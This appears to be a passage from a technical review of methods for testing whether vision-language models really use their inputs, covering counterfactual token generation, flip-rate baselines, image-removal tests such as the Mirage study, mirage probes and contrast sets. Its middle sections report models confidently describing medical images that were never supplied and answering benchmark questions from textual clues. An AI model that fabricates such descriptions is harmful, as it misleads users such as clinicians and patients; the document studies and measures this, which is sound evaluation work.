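*Perception as Controlled Hallucination* uses a pair of cases to defend its view that perception requires production, and not just difference-making. In its version of the Censor, a person looks at a clock while wearing a device that can stimulate their brain to give them the same experience. A detector in the shelf registers the clock and delays the device, so normal sight produces the experience first. The paper considers it obvious that this person sees the clock. Energy travels from the clock to the eye and on to the brain, so the production requirement is met, even though the person would have had the same experience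 without the clock.

A companion case, the Detector, reverses the arrangement. The device produces the experience, and the detector would switch the device off if there were no clock. Since there is a clock, the detector sends no signal. The experience depends on the clock, but no energy passes from the clock to the experience. The paper argues that this person doesn't see the clock, because Grice's person with the stimulated cortex didn't see it, and adding a detector that does nothing could hardly give them sight.

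One difficulty is that many ordinary causes work through absences. Jonathan Schaffer's example is a shot to the heart, which kills because oxygenated blood no longer reaches the brain. The paper accepts difference-making for such cases but holds that perception needs a more robust connection. It claims to give only some reason for this view. An earlier draft allows that someone could instead reject the production requirement because it implies that, if predictive processing is right, much ordinary perception is hallucination.

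If the production requirement is correct, an input-changing test gives the wrong result in both cases. It finds no dependence in the Censor, where the person sees, and clear dependence in the Detector, where they don't. But the physical version of the requirement is of little use for models. A typical vision-language model feeds the visual tokens into its calculations on every run, so there is a physical connection even when the image makes no difference to the answer. And a zero inside a network can carry as much information as any other number, so the distinction between a signal and an absence means little. The question of which route was active on a given run still applies to models, and testers investigate it by intervening on the routes. They are still testing whether a change makes a difference to the output, but they make the change at an intermediate stage and hold the backups fixed.

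### Measuring information instead

Trimmer (2004), in *An information theoretic approach to veridical hallucination*, replaces Lewis's criteria with criteria from information theory, the mathematics of how much a signal reveals about its source, and looks for cases where the two disagree. A standard measure is mutual information, which for scenes $S$ and experiences $E$ is

$$MI(S;E) = \sum_{s,e} p(s,e)\,\log_2 \frac{p(s,e)}{p(s)\,p(e)}$$

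In the Censor, every scene leads to the same experience, so the mutual information is zero, which agrees with Lewis. In the Screen, an observer who only watched would measure high mutual information, even though the screen causes nothing. A tester therefore has to choose the inputs independently of everything else that might affect the output.

Mutual information can also be high when a model distinguishes between inputs but gives the wrong answers. If a tester shows X-rays with fluid on the left, right, both sides or neither equally often, a model that is always correct scores 2 bits, the maximum, and so does one that consistently gives a different wrong answer for each kind of X-ray. This is a good reason to report accuracy alongside the information score.

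To reveal stepwise dependence in the Censor case, a tester has to vary the intermediate stage directly while the censor stays idle. Measuring each step while varying only the scene is not enough, because the intermediate stage varies but the experience never does. The measured information between the stage and the experience is therefore also zero.

The score is an average over many inputs, so it measures how well a model can distinguish inputs but doesn't show what produced a particular answer. Estimating it also requires repeated runs. If a tester shows each of the four kinds of X-ray only once, a model that picks among the four answers at random will score about 1.3 bits on average, even though the true value is zero.

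## Telling a changed answer from chance variation

Lewis assumed that each scene would cause one particular experience, but a language model can give different answers when run twice on the same input. If a tester swaps an X-ray and the answer changes from "Yes" to "No", they need to know how often that change happens when the X-ray stays the same.

### Where the randomness comes from

*Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues, 2024) describes how a language model writes one token at a time. The network takes the prompt and the text so far and gives a probability to every possible next token. A sampler draws one token at random from those probabilities and adds it to the text, and the process repeats until the model produces an end marker. A setting called temperature controls how evenly the probability is spread. As the temperature approaches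 zero, the sampler almost always picks the most probable token.

Suppose a model answers "Yes" with probability 0.7 and "No" with probability 0.3, whatever film it receives. The chance that one run on the original film and one on an altered film disagree is

$$0.7 \times 0.3 + 0.3 \times 0.7 = 0.42$$

So 42% of answers would change even though the film makes no difference.

Now suppose the alteration lowers the probability of "Yes" from 0.7 to 0.5. The two runs disagree with probability 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.50. That is only 8 points above the chance level, although the probability of "Yes" has fallen by 20 points. If the alteration had instead raised the probability to 0.9, the runs would disagree only 34% of the time, less often than with no dependence. Flip rates from independent runs are therefore a poor measure of dependence. A better measure is the difference between the two probabilities,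 each estimated by running the model many times on that input.

### What it would tend to answer, and what it would have answered

Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024), in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models*, apply Pearl's three levels of causal reasoning to language models. For the X-ray, the levels correspond to these questions:

1. Association: how often does the model answer "Yes" on films that show fluid?
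2. Intervention: how often would it answer "Yes" if a tester gave it a clear film?
3. Counterfactual: the model answered "Yes" to this film on this run. What would it have answered on this run if the film had been clear?

The total effect in the basic test belongs to the second level. In the example it is 0.7 − 0.5 = 0.2, which describes what the model tends to do. It doesn't determine whether this particular "Yes" would have become "No". Running the model again on the clear film doesn't either, because the new run uses a new random draw. Lewis's condition concerns what would have happened on this occasion, so it corresponds most closely to the third level.

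### Reusing the random draw

To answer the third question, a tester has to change the film and keep the randomness. The Gumbel-max construction makes this possible by separating the model's probabilities from the random numbers that the sampler uses:

1. For every possible token $t$, draw a random number $G_t$ from the Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a long right tail.
2. Add it to the logarithm of the token's probability, and output the token with the highest total, $\log p_t + G_t$.
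3. Store the random numbers.
4. Change the input, let the model compute new probabilities $p'_t$, and output the token with the highest $\log p'_t + G_t$, using the stored numbers.

Ravfogel and colleagues prove that this procedure selects each token with exactly the probability the model gave it. The procedure therefore leaves the distribution of outputs for each input unchanged and affects only how the outputs for the two inputs are paired.

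In the example, the model answers "Yes" when $G_{No} - G_{Yes}$ is less than $\log(p_{Yes}/p_{No})$. This threshold is log(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85, for the original film and log(0.5/0.5) = 0 for the altered one.

| $G_{No} - G_{Yes}$ | Share of runs | Original film | Altered film |
|---|---|---|---|
| below 0 | 50% | Yes | Yes |
| 0 to 0.85 | 20% | Yes | No |
| above 0.85 | 30% | No | No |

The flip rate is now 20%, the same as the difference between the two probabilities. The rate would be zero if the film made no difference. For individual outputs, the table shows that 0.2/0.7, or about 29%, of the "Yes" answers would have become "No", and every "No" would have stayed the same.

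If nobody stored the random numbers, the tester can still draw numbers that are consistent with the observed output. Ravfogel and colleagues first draw the winning token's total, then draw every other total from a distribution cut off at that value. The result is a probability (29% for an observed "Yes") rather than a definite answer.

For longer outputs, the tester reuses the random numbers position by position. Chatzi and colleagues had a model write a story about Captain Lyra, then changed her name to Maeve in the first sentence and regenerated the rest. The next sentence stayed the same, but the story soon diverged and ended with a lovers' reunion instead of a lonely voyage. Once one token differs, the model computes every later probability from different text. Replaying an agent's run is harder because the outside world has its own randomness. Farzaneh, D'Oro and Simeone (2026) had to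 estimate that randomness in *Should I Have Expressed a Different Intent?*

### The answer depends on the noise model

The 20% flip rate depends on how the random draw links the two runs, as well as on the probabilities. Probabilities of 0.7 and 0.5 are compatible with any flip rate from 20% to 80%, and Gumbel-max gives the lowest.

With three possible answers, even ordinary samplers can give different results. Inverse transform sampling, a common alternative, lays the probabilities end to end on a line from 0 to 1 and picks a random point. Suppose a model locates fluid on the left, right or both sides with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and altering the film changes these to 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4.

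| Sampler | Answers that change | "Right" answers that change |
|---|---|---|
| Inverse transform, order left, right, both | 40% | 67% |
| Inverse transform, order right, left, both | 20% | 0% |
| Gumbel-max | 25% | 17% |

All three samplers produce the same probabilities on each film, so no number of ordinary runs could reveal which one the software uses.

One argument for Gumbel-max is that it is counterfactually stable, meaning it replaces the original token with another only if the other token's probability has grown relative to the original's. In an example from Chatzi and colleagues, a sampler picks "A" when the probabilities of "A" and "B" are 0.6 and 0.4. If they change to 0.7 and 0.3, a stable sampler must still pick "A". Ravfogel and colleagues add that if a sampler adds independent noise from a single distribution to each token's score and picks the token with the highest total,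 only Gumbel noise gives the right probabilities when there are more than two tokens. But they acknowledge that other kinds of samplers can also be stable, and Chatzi and colleagues cite work arguing that stability itself needs justifying for each application.

This is less of a problem when the tester controls the software, because the sampler used determines the noise model. According to *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation* (Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025), the default sampler in PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, implements Gumbel-max. For a hosted model with an unknown sampler, the tester must assume a noise model, so the difference in probabilities is the safer result to report.

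### When the same token means something else

Reusing noise token by token can also preserve the chosen token instead of its meaning. Pona, Kazemi and colleagues (2025), in *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents*, give the example of a text game in which an agent sees a bear and picks option 2, which is to hide. In the counterfactual, the agent meets a lion, and option 2 is to face the animal. The token-level method makes "2" more likely because the agent picked "2" before, so it makes a cautious agent more likely to act recklessly.

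Pona and colleagues' alternative adds a variable for the meaning of the action, such as whether it is cautious. The method infers the noise behind the observed meaning, works out which meaning that noise would produce in the new scene, and favours actions with that meaning. They tested it on 250 short biographies, after altering GPT-2-XL's internal states to make its text more typical of biographies of women. The person's most probable profession changed in 4% of cases with their method and in 40% with the token-level method.

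The figure is low partly because the method uses the observed profession to choose the new text. The method also requires many samples and someone to decide which meanings count. It is useful for asking what a cautious agent would do elsewhere, but it doesn't reproduce what the actual sampler would have output. In an X-ray test with lettered options, a simpler precaution is to keep the options in the same order, so that "A" means the same thing in both runs.

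### Comparing free-text answers

A flip is easy to count when the answers are "Yes" and "No". In free text, almost any two runs differ in wording, and the tester has to judge whether they differ in meaning. Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models*, propose a procedure that needs only the model's outputs:

1. Collect several answers to the original input and the same number to the altered one.
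2. Use an embedding model, which turns text into vectors, to score how similar each pair of answers is.
3. Compare the similarities among the original answers with those between original and altered answers, and measure how far the two sets of scores differ.
4. Shuffle all the answers into two random groups many times, and count how often the shuffled groups differ at least as much as the real ones.

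If that happens rarely, chance is an unlikely explanation for the difference. The shuffling matters because the score in step 3 is above zero even when nothing has changed. Rauba and colleagues found that telling GPT-4 to act as a doctor before answering a medical question gave a score of 0.22, which was not significant, while telling it to act as a comedian gave a significant score of 0.32.

The test can detect only differences that the similarity score captures. "There is fluid on the left" and "There is no fluid on the left" share nearly all their words, and an embedding model might rate them as similar. For a specific question, a safer method is to have a person or a second model sort the answers into categories such as "fluid", "no fluid" and "unclear", without being shown which input each answer came from.

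### Decision margins

A flip also hides how close the model was to changing its answer. The decision margin is the difference between the log-probabilities a model gives to two competing answers. *Seeing without Looking* (2026) computes it at the first token of the answer:

$$\Delta = \log P(\text{yes}) - \log P(\text{no})$$

The margin is positive when "Yes" is more probable than "No" and negative when it is less probable. Calculating it takes one pass through the network and no sampling. If a change to the film lowers the probability of "Yes" from 0.95 to 0.85, and "No" has the remaining probability, the margin falls from 2.94 to 1.73. A tester who recorded only the most probable answer would miss this change, because that answer is still "Yes".

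In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) found a real effect that barely showed in the number of changed answers. They asked Qwen3-32B whether biographies described a professor or a nurse, then swapped the gendered words. Making a biography female lowered the margin in favour of "professor" by about 0.5. But margins varied so widely, with a standard deviation of roughly 15 to 20, that the swap changed the answer only 0.7 percentage points more often than a paraphrase did.

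Flip rates also depend on how many cases were close to begin with. *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (2026) derives this for small random disturbances to a model's scores. If $\rho(0)$ is the density of cases at the boundary and $|\Delta g|$ is the size of the change in margin, then

$$\text{flip rate} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\rho(0)\,\mathbb{E}|\Delta g|$$

An average change of 0.4 would flip 2% of answers at a density of 0.1 and 8% at a density of 0.4. When the change comes from the evidence rather than random noise, a higher flip rate on one test set may likewise only mean that the set contains more borderline cases.

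Margins require access to the model's probabilities, which some companies don't provide. The first-token version is also unsuitable for a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers.

### Which baseline to use

The simplest baseline is to run the same input again. *Most of the LLM Routing Gap Is Task Type* (2026) compared two runs of each of 14 models and found that 221 of 4,116 results (5.4%) flipped. The number ranged from none for Gemini 3.7 Flash to 32 of 294 for DeepSeek V4 Flash, so each model needs its own baseline. Two runs are too few to distinguish an unstable model from a temporary fault in the service.

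A model may react to any edit, even an irrelevant one, so rerunning the same prompt isn't enough. *Noise Floor Audit for Agent Benchmarks* (2026) found that between 0.7% and 2.7% of items flipped at least once when the prompt stayed the same. Rewording the prompt without changing the request caused much more variation. For one Llama model, the typical variation was about 58 times as large.

Yang and colleagues found that changing a patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions flipped 14.9% of DeepSeek-R1's answers, but paraphrasing one sentence flipped 14.1%, so the first figure alone could overstate the effect of gender. In a second experiment, 14 of 24 comparisons showed more change than repeated sampling could explain, but 12 of those 14 did not exceed the paraphrase baseline. The paraphrase should alter about as much text as the edit being tested, because more rewording can flip more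 answers. On one question, the flip rate rose from 6% to 14% as the share of reworded tokens rose from 5% to 60%.

A test with this baseline can still detect strong dependence. When Yang and colleagues swapped the gendered words and asked "Is this patient male?", 87% of the smaller Llama model's answers flipped. But a paraphrase can accidentally change the meaning, which raises the baseline and can hide a weak effect. For images, the control edit in the basic test serves as the baseline. Tests that plant a false document need matching runs with nothing planted.

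### How many runs are enough

Statistical power is the chance that a test detects a real effect. For 80% power to detect the fall from 0.7 to 0.5 at the usual 5% significance level, a tester needs roughly 90 independent runs on each film. Comparing the disagreement rates instead (50% against 42%) would take roughly 600 pairs of each kind.

Sharing the random draw reduces the number. Corvelo Benz and colleagues compare models rather than inputs, but their formula carries over. If $R$ and $R'$ are 1 when the model answers "Yes" to the original and altered films and 0 otherwise, then

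$$\text{Var}_{\text{independent}}(R - R') = \text{Var}_{\text{shared}}(R - R') + 2\,\text{Cov}_{\text{shared}}(R, R')$$

In the example this is 0.46 = 0.16 + 0.30, so shared draws give the same precision with 65% fewer runs. Corvelo Benz and colleagues needed up to 75% fewer in their experiments. Shared draws remove only the sampling noise, so the control edit is still needed.

Testing many alterations makes a false alarm more likely. With 20 independent tests at the 5% level and no real effects, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%. Rauba and colleagues suggest dividing the significance level by the number of tests, which requires more runs to keep the same power. With too few runs, a negative result is very little evidence that an alteration has no effect. With 20 runs on each film, a tester would miss the fall from 0.7 to 0.5 about three times in four.

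## Removing the input

The simplest way to change the evidence is to remove it and ask the same question. Researchers did this early in work on visual question answering, in which a model answers written questions about photographs. Singla, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?*, recount that in 2017 Goyal and colleagues found models that could answer correctly from the question alone. Goyal's group then released a balanced version of the data set, in which guessing "yes" no longer worked. A year later, Agrawal and colleagues exposed the same reliance on language by changing which answers usually went with which questions between training and testing.

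### Ways to take an image away

A tester can send the question with no image, a plain black or grey image, random noise or an unrelated photograph. Some models require an image, so *Seeing without Looking* uses a black picture of fixed size as its "no image" condition. The tester can also give the questions to a text-only model, but this tests the questions rather than the original model. If the text-only model does well, many of the answers can be inferred from the wording.

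These variants can give opposite results. In *Visual Grounding in Zero-Shot Vision-Language Control* (2026), vision-language models chose an action based on a picture of a road. Replacing the picture with a grey rectangle left 90% of SmolVLM's actions unchanged, but removing the picture entirely left only 10% unchanged. Like the Light Meter, SmolVLM responds to the presence of a picture much more than to its content.

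MiniCPM-V-4.5 changed its action on every picture when the researchers blanked it, removed it or replaced it with noise. When they substituted a picture of another scene, it kept the same action 98.6% of the time. Unless nearly all the scenes called for the same action, the model wasn't responding to what the pictures showed, even though it would get a perfect score on a removal test. Removal tests also need a baseline, because a model's actions can change even when its input doesn't. Blanking the picture changed 77% of Kimi K3's actions, but showing it the identical picture again changed 79%.

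A blank image can also affect a model's output. *Bridging the Missing-Modality Gap* (2026) compared text-only input with all-black images, all-white images and random stand-ins for the visual tokens. Most of these made little difference, but some made the model less accurate and its confidence less reliable. It is therefore safest to run more than one variant and report which ones.

### The Mirage study

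In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) ran removal tests on leading commercial models from 2025. They wrote Phantom-0, a set of 200 questions about images that don't exist, ten in each of 20 categories. In a typical question, they ask what type of fracture is visible in "this chest X-ray". They attached no image and didn't mention that it was missing. They call it a mirage when a model describes the missing image without expressing any doubt.

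On average, the models did this more than 60% of the time. When the researchers added a common instruction to base statements on the visual evidence, most models did it 90% to 100% of the time. The details were specific and inconsistent. When asked to identify the tissue on a slide, GPT-5 reported kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 reported heart muscle.

The descriptions also leaned towards disease. Asadi and colleagues asked Gemini-3-Pro for a diagnosis 200 times for each of five kinds of medical image, without supplying any images, and diseases together outnumbered normal findings. But they told the model that one image was attached, so the test measured how it handles a false statement as well as a missing image.

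The mirage rate can also include replies that don't fit the definition of a mirage. GPT-5 graded the replies and was told to check only whether each one mentioned a missing image or expressed uncertainty, so a short, confident answer that described nothing visual would count as a mirage. With ten questions per category, the rate for any one category is also very imprecise.

Asadi and colleagues then gave four models the questions from six standard benchmarks, with and without the images. Without images, the models kept 70% to 80% of their normal accuracy on average. The share ranged from 60% to 99% across individual benchmarks and was generally highest for medical ones. The prompts for the multiple-choice benchmarks required exactly one answer, so a model that detected the missing image was still told to pick an option. High accuracy without images therefore shows that the text contains useful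 clues, but it doesn't show that the model failed to detect the missing image.

The clearest evidence of such clues came from a text-only model. Asadi and colleagues trained a small, 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 on 100,000 questions from ReXVQA, a large benchmark about chest X-rays, with all the images removed. On held-out questions, it outperformed every frontier model they compared it with and beat the radiologists by more than 10% on average. This is strong evidence against using ReXVQA scores to measure X-ray reading. It doesn't show that the other models used the same clues, because the small model had been trained on questions from the same source.

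### Guessing with and without permission

Test designers often look for questions that don't need an image by telling a model that the image is missing and asking it to guess. Asadi and colleagues compared this "guess mode" with "mirage mode", in which they didn't tell the model that the image was missing. GPT-5.1 was less accurate in guess mode on all three benchmarks tested. On MMMU-Pro, which covers 30 academic subjects, accuracy was higher in mirage mode for 23 subjects, higher in guess mode for five, and equal for two.

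The researchers suggest that a model in mirage mode uses hidden patterns in the benchmark that it doesn't use when guessing openly. They report, as evidence, that naming the benchmark in the prompt made Gemini-3-Pro more accurate without images. But the guess-mode prompt also required a written reason for the answer, and the comparison had no control for changes in wording. The safer conclusion is that asking a model to guess can underestimate how many questions it can answer without the image.

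### Correcting the mirage score for chance

The 70% to 80% figure is an average of what Asadi and colleagues call the mirage score, which is accuracy without images divided by accuracy with them. This ratio gives credit for luck. On questions with four options, a model that knows nothing without the image scores 25%. If it scores 50% with the image, its mirage score is 50%, although the text told it nothing. Subtracting the chance rate $c$ from both accuracies removes the problem:

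$$M = \frac{A_{\text{without}}}{A_{\text{with}}}, \qquad M_c = \frac{A_{\text{without}} - c}{A_{\text{with}} - c}$$

The correction matters for the study's own results. MedXpertQA-MM is a medical benchmark with five options per question, so $c$ is 20%.

| Model | Without images | With images | Mirage score | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 43.9% | 65.5% | 67% | 52% |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 49.2% | 65.9% | 75% | 64% |
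| Gemini-3-Pro | 37.9% | 77.8% | 49% | 31% |

Even after the correction, the text alone accounts for much of the accuracy. But these figures, from the study's benchmark-cleaning experiment, conflict with one of its main claims. Asadi and colleagues state that for every model and benchmark, accuracy without images exceeded the accuracy that images added. For Gemini-3-Pro, images added 39.9 points to a no-image base of 37.9 on MedXpertQA-MM, and 36.7 points to a base of 32.1 on MicroVQA, a microscopy benchmark.

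Chance has an even larger effect on yes/no questions. *Jako Tako or Fluent?* (Kołos, Statkiewicz and colleagues, 2026) tested later models on questions about images from Polish culture. GPT-5.4 answered 78.7% of the yes/no questions correctly with the image and 52.2% without it. Its mirage score would be 66%, close to the range in the earlier study, but correcting for chance reduces it to 8%.

### How B-Clean selects its questions

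Asadi and colleagues also propose a way to repair existing benchmarks, which they call B-Clean:

1. Run every model in the comparison without the images.
2. Remove each question that at least one model answered correctly.
3. If desired, train a text-only model on the removed questions and any public training set, and remove the questions it can answer too.
4. Compare the models, with images, on the questions that remain.

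They applied it to three models without the optional step. It removed 74.3% of MedXpertQA-MM, 75.3% of MMMU-Pro and 77.0% of MicroVQA.

Much of this could happen by luck. If three models guess independently among five options, the chance that at least one is right is $1 - 0.8^3 = 48.8\%$, so a benchmark with no textual clues would lose nearly half its questions. With four options, the number given in the study for MMMU-Pro, it would lose 57.8%.

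The selection also lowers scores on the remaining questions. Suppose a model can read the answer from the image on 40% of five-option questions. On the rest, it repeats the answer it would have given without the image, which is right one time in five. Its score on the full benchmark is 0.40 + 0.60 × 0.20 = 52%. B-Clean removes every question the model answers correctly without the image, so the repeated answers that remain are all wrong and the score drops to 40%, even though the model reads images as well as before. If it made a new random guess each time, its score would stay at 52%, so the size of the drop depends on how consistently a model repeats its guesses. The remaining questions are probably also harder, since three models have already failed them.

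The MicroVQA results fit this explanation. GPT-5.1's accuracy fell from 61.5% to 15.4%, which is below the 20% expected from random guessing, though with only 240 questions left the shortfall could be due to chance. B-Clean also removed most of the questions on which images had helped. GPT-5.1 answered about 641 questions correctly with images and 456 without, so it answered at least 185 correctly only when it had the image. B-Clean kept just 37 of those and removed the other 148 or more because a different model had answered them correctly without the image.

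The order of the models changed on two of the three benchmarks. GPT-5.1 and Gemini-2.5-Pro are now 1.1 points apart on one and 2.0 on the other, gaps too small to rank them on about 430 and 510 questions. But GPT-5.1's earlier eight-point lead on MMMU-Pro disappeared. Asadi and colleagues warn that cleaned scores depend on the set of models and shouldn't be read as absolute measures. It would be simpler to keep every question and report accuracy with the image, accuracy without it and the chance rate side by side.

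### Questions that text doesn't answer

On other benchmarks, accuracy falls sharply when the image is removed. Singla and colleagues took 540 images from public benchmarks and asked Gemini-2.5-Pro to write four new questions about each. It wrote three of them using the original question or smaller questions about the image as a guide, and the fourth from the image alone. Six open models answered 40% to 69% of the original questions correctly with the image and 5% to 9% without it. On the new questions, accuracy without the image ranged from about 1% to 9%.

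Because the images stay the same, Singla and colleagues can compare the effect of different wordings. Qwen3.5-9B's accuracy with the image fell from 69.3% on the original questions to 42.0% on questions written from the image alone. Most of this 27-point drop probably comes from the new questions being harder. Singla and colleagues attribute it to the new wording giving fewer clues, but accuracy without the image fell only from 8.7% to 3.9%, so a loss of textual clues can explain only a small part of the drop.

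Some of the contrast with the Mirage study comes from how each study asked its questions. Blind guessing would score 20% to 50% on multiple-choice or yes/no questions, so scores of 5% to 9% suggest that the models usually had to produce an answer rather than pick one, or that they often declined. Refusals count as wrong answers, so a model that declines may seem to have no prior even if it has one. Singla and colleagues left the commercial models out of this test to save money. They conclude that models can't answer these questions from textual priors, but they showed only that six fairly small models didn't. A text-only model trained on similar questions might do better, as one did on ReXVQA.

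Kołos and colleagues' results for later models need similar care. Without the image, GPT-5.4's accuracy fell from 56.6% to 7.6% on open-ended questions and from 62.5% to 24.0% on multiple-choice ones. A multiple-choice answer counted as correct only if the model gave it in every rotation of the options, which would happen 0.4% of the time with random guessing. Even so, the 24.0% is not clear evidence of knowledge, because a model that always picked the same option without knowing the answer, wherever that option appeared in the list, would be right about 23% of the time, given an average of 4.3 options.

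These low scores also don't show that models have become less reliant on text since 2025, because while building the benchmark, Kołos and colleagues reworded or removed questions that models could answer without the image. The choice of pictures also affects accuracy. *Can Vision-Language Models Truly Understand Images?* (2026) replaced images with noise and found much lower accuracy on questions about pictures that defy common sense than on comparable questions about ordinary ones. Accuracy without the image therefore measures how well a model's prior fits a particular test set.

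### Why a right answer without the image proves little about the answer with it

A model that answers "Yes" with and without the X-ray may not use the image at all, or it may use the image when there is one and fall back on its prior when there isn't. Removing the image can't distinguish these cases. Asadi and colleagues accept this and say they don't claim that models never use images. Their guess-mode result is a further reason for caution. If one added sentence changes how a model behaves without an image, that behaviour is a poor guide to how it behaves with an image.

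Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, explain why a model could learn to ignore images. Training reduces a loss, which is higher the less probable the model considered the right answers. Let $Q$ be the question, $V$ the image and $A$ the answer. The best model that ignores images and the best model overall differ in loss by

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{text}} - \mathcal{L}^{*} = I(A;V \mid Q)$$

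which is the information the image adds once the question is known. If the image always settles a yes/no question and both answers are equally common, this is 1 bit. If "yes" is right 90% of the time, it is only 0.47 bits, so training gives the model less reason to look.

This argument shows that a model can ignore the image with little penalty, but not that any particular model does. Ahmed and colleagues add that ordinary training data contain no questions with missing or unrelated images. Nothing in training therefore determines how a model responds to such questions, and a tester who removes an image is observing the model in a situation it wasn't trained on.

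### Mirage probes

Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage Probes*, looked inside two open models for signs that an answer given with an image was really a mirage. A probe is a small classifier that tries to predict some property from a model's internal activations. To train one, they needed examples with labels, which they produced by comparing runs:

1. Reword each question four times and collect the model's answers with and without the image.
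2. Label an answer given with the image "mirage-like" if the answer without the image is the same and uses similar words.
3. Label it "non-mirage-like" if, without the image, the model says that it is unsure or can't answer.
4. Leave out the remaining cases, and pair answers about the same image that have opposite labels.

On questions about radiology images, a linear probe on the paired data was 75% accurate for Ovis2.5-2B and 72% accurate for Qwen3-32B-VL. A classifier given only the words of the answers was 62% and 59% accurate. A probe on the difference between the activations with and without the image was 97% and 96% accurate.

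The labels are the main weakness. If a model answers "fluid" because of the film but would have given the same answer without it, the answer counts as mirage-like. If a model declines to answer without a film, its answer with one counts as non-mirage-like, even if the film's presence only triggered an answer from the model's prior. The labels describe what the model does without the image, so the probe may have learned to predict when the model will decline. The difference probe's high accuracy is also less impressive because the probe uses activations from the no-image condition, which determines the label.

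The evidence is also thinner outside radiology. For Ovis2.5-2B on MedXpertQA, the linear probe scored 68% and the words-only classifier 67%, with just 18 paired training examples. For attention components, Ben-Levi and colleagues report the best test accuracy found across all layers, which favours layers that scored well by chance.

They suggest that there are two kinds of mirage, one where the model answers from text and one where it forms a false internal image. They call this a hypothesis and describe their main finding as correlational. Testing it would require changing the activations and checking whether the answer changes.

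### Comparing answers while a system is in use

Asadi and colleagues propose running the comparison every time a system answers a question. *MARCUS* (O'Sullivan, Asadi and colleagues, 2026) presents a system with such a check for interpreting heart scans and electrocardiograms. The code release, AshleyLab's *MARCUS* (2026), describes three steps. The system first rephrases the question three times and compares the answers. It then asks the question without the image and flags the original answer if the model is similarly confident. Finally, it computes a confidence score from how well the answers to the rephrasings agree and how much difference the image made. If the score is low, the system declines to answer or adds a warning.

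AshleyLab reports a mirage rate of 0%, compared with about 38% for GPT-5 Thinking. The check should be good at catching images that never arrived, because both runs then have the same input. Software could detect many of those cases with less computation by confirming that a file is attached. When the image is present, a similar answer without it is ambiguous, for the reasons above. If most electrocardiograms are normal and the model defaults to "normal" without an image, the check may reject correct readings of normal ones. Asadi and colleagues say that the check preserves diagnostic accuracy, but a hospital would also need to know how often it withholds an answer that came from the scan.

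Other methods test whether the image suits the question. In *Detect Before You Leap*, Miah, Haque and colleagues (2026) used CLIP, a separate network that scores how well images and text match. Fourteen vision-language models had mirage rates of 57.3% to 75.0% on blank, noisy or unrelated images, and the CLIP check reduced this to 7.5%. The check can stop a model from answering about the wrong image, but when the image is suitable, it doesn't show whether the model used it.

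Ahmed and colleagues instead trained models to decline when the image was unsuitable. They showed each training question with its proper image, a blank image, a wrong image of the same kind and a wrong image of a different kind. Across ten models, this reduced mirage rates on unsuitable images from 45.0–88.2% to 2.9–18.1%. However, models sometimes declined when the image was fine, and one did so on 3.5% to 25.0% of valid images, depending on the training run. Mirages on blank images disappeared. Most of those that remained involved wrong images of the same kind, which a model can detect only by noticing what the picture shows as well as what kind of picture it is.

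## Swapping the input for another

Swapping an X-ray for another patient's, unlike removing it, still gives the model a natural image, as in ordinary use. The question stays the same, and the tester knows the right answer for both X-rays. If the question is whether the X-ray shows fluid, and only the first one does, a model that reads X-rays should change its answer from "Yes" to "No".

Removing an input does not predict what the model's new answer should be. When Lotfinia and colleagues replaced every chest X-ray with the same photograph of a cat, three models that do use X-rays said "No" every time they gave an answer. Their accuracy with the cat photograph therefore depended on how many questions had "No" as the correct answer, not on how they read X-rays.

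### Balanced pairs and contrast sets

The idea is about as old as visual question answering. *Yin and Yang* (2015) paired nearly every yes/no question with two closely related clipart scenes, one where the answer was "yes" and one where it was "no".

In *Making the V in VQA Matter*, Goyal, Khot and colleagues (2016) did the same for photographs and for questions of every kind. They showed workers the 24 photographs most similar to the original and asked them to pick one for which the question still made sense but had a different answer. Ten other people then answered the question about the chosen photograph. The answer had been "yes" for 98% of questions beginning "Is there a clock" and "no" for 69% of those beginning "Is the man standing", so a model could still have guessed from the wording even if "yes" and "no" were equally common across the whole data set. A model that sees only the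 question gives the same answer for both photographs in a pair, so it must get at least one wrong.

Workers found no suitable photograph for 22% of questions, and in about 9% of cases the most common new answer was the same as the old one. One leading model of the time, trained on the original data, gave the same answer to both photographs in 59.9% of pairs and got both right in only 13.5%. So in at least 26.6% of pairs, it changed its answer but got at least one photograph wrong. After training on the balanced data, it gave the same answer in 49.4% of pairs and got both right in 17.7%.

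Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, extended the pair to a set. Experts make a contrast set by changing a test example slightly, usually so that the right answer changes. A model is consistent on a set only if it gets the original and every changed example right. In one of their ten data sets, a model must judge whether a sentence about two photographs is true, and they changed the sentence or replaced a photograph. The model they tested scored 76.4% on the original test and 61.1% on the changed examples, and was consistent on 30.1% of the sets.

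The last figure is less bad than it sounds, because these sets had only about three examples each. A model with those accuracies would be consistent on roughly 27% of the sets even if its errors were unrelated. Gardner and colleagues also warn that contrast sets have only "negative predictive power". Failing one shows that a model hasn't learned the right distinction, but passing one doesn't show that it has, because nobody can write out every nearby input.

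### The chest X-ray audit

Lotfinia and colleagues applied swaps to eight systems. Five are vision-language models, three of them general-purpose (Gemma-4-26B, Qwen3-VL-32B and Mistral-Small-4-119B) and two medical (MedGemma-1.5-4B and LLaVA-Med-7B). Two controls, MedGemma-27B-text and DeepSeek-R1-7B, receive the question but no image. The eighth, RAD-DINO, is an image encoder with a simple classifier for each finding (the radiologist's word for a visible abnormality) and receives no text.

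The 2,548 yes/no questions concern X-rays from one American hospital collection, MIMIC-CXR. In 452 of them, a radiologist had marked the finding with a box, so the right answer is always "Yes". Another 1,400 cover 13 findings, with 50 X-rays that show each finding and 50 that don't, plus 100 normal X-rays. The other 696 ask whether a sentence from a report describes the X-ray accurately, and 576 of those sentences contain a planted error.

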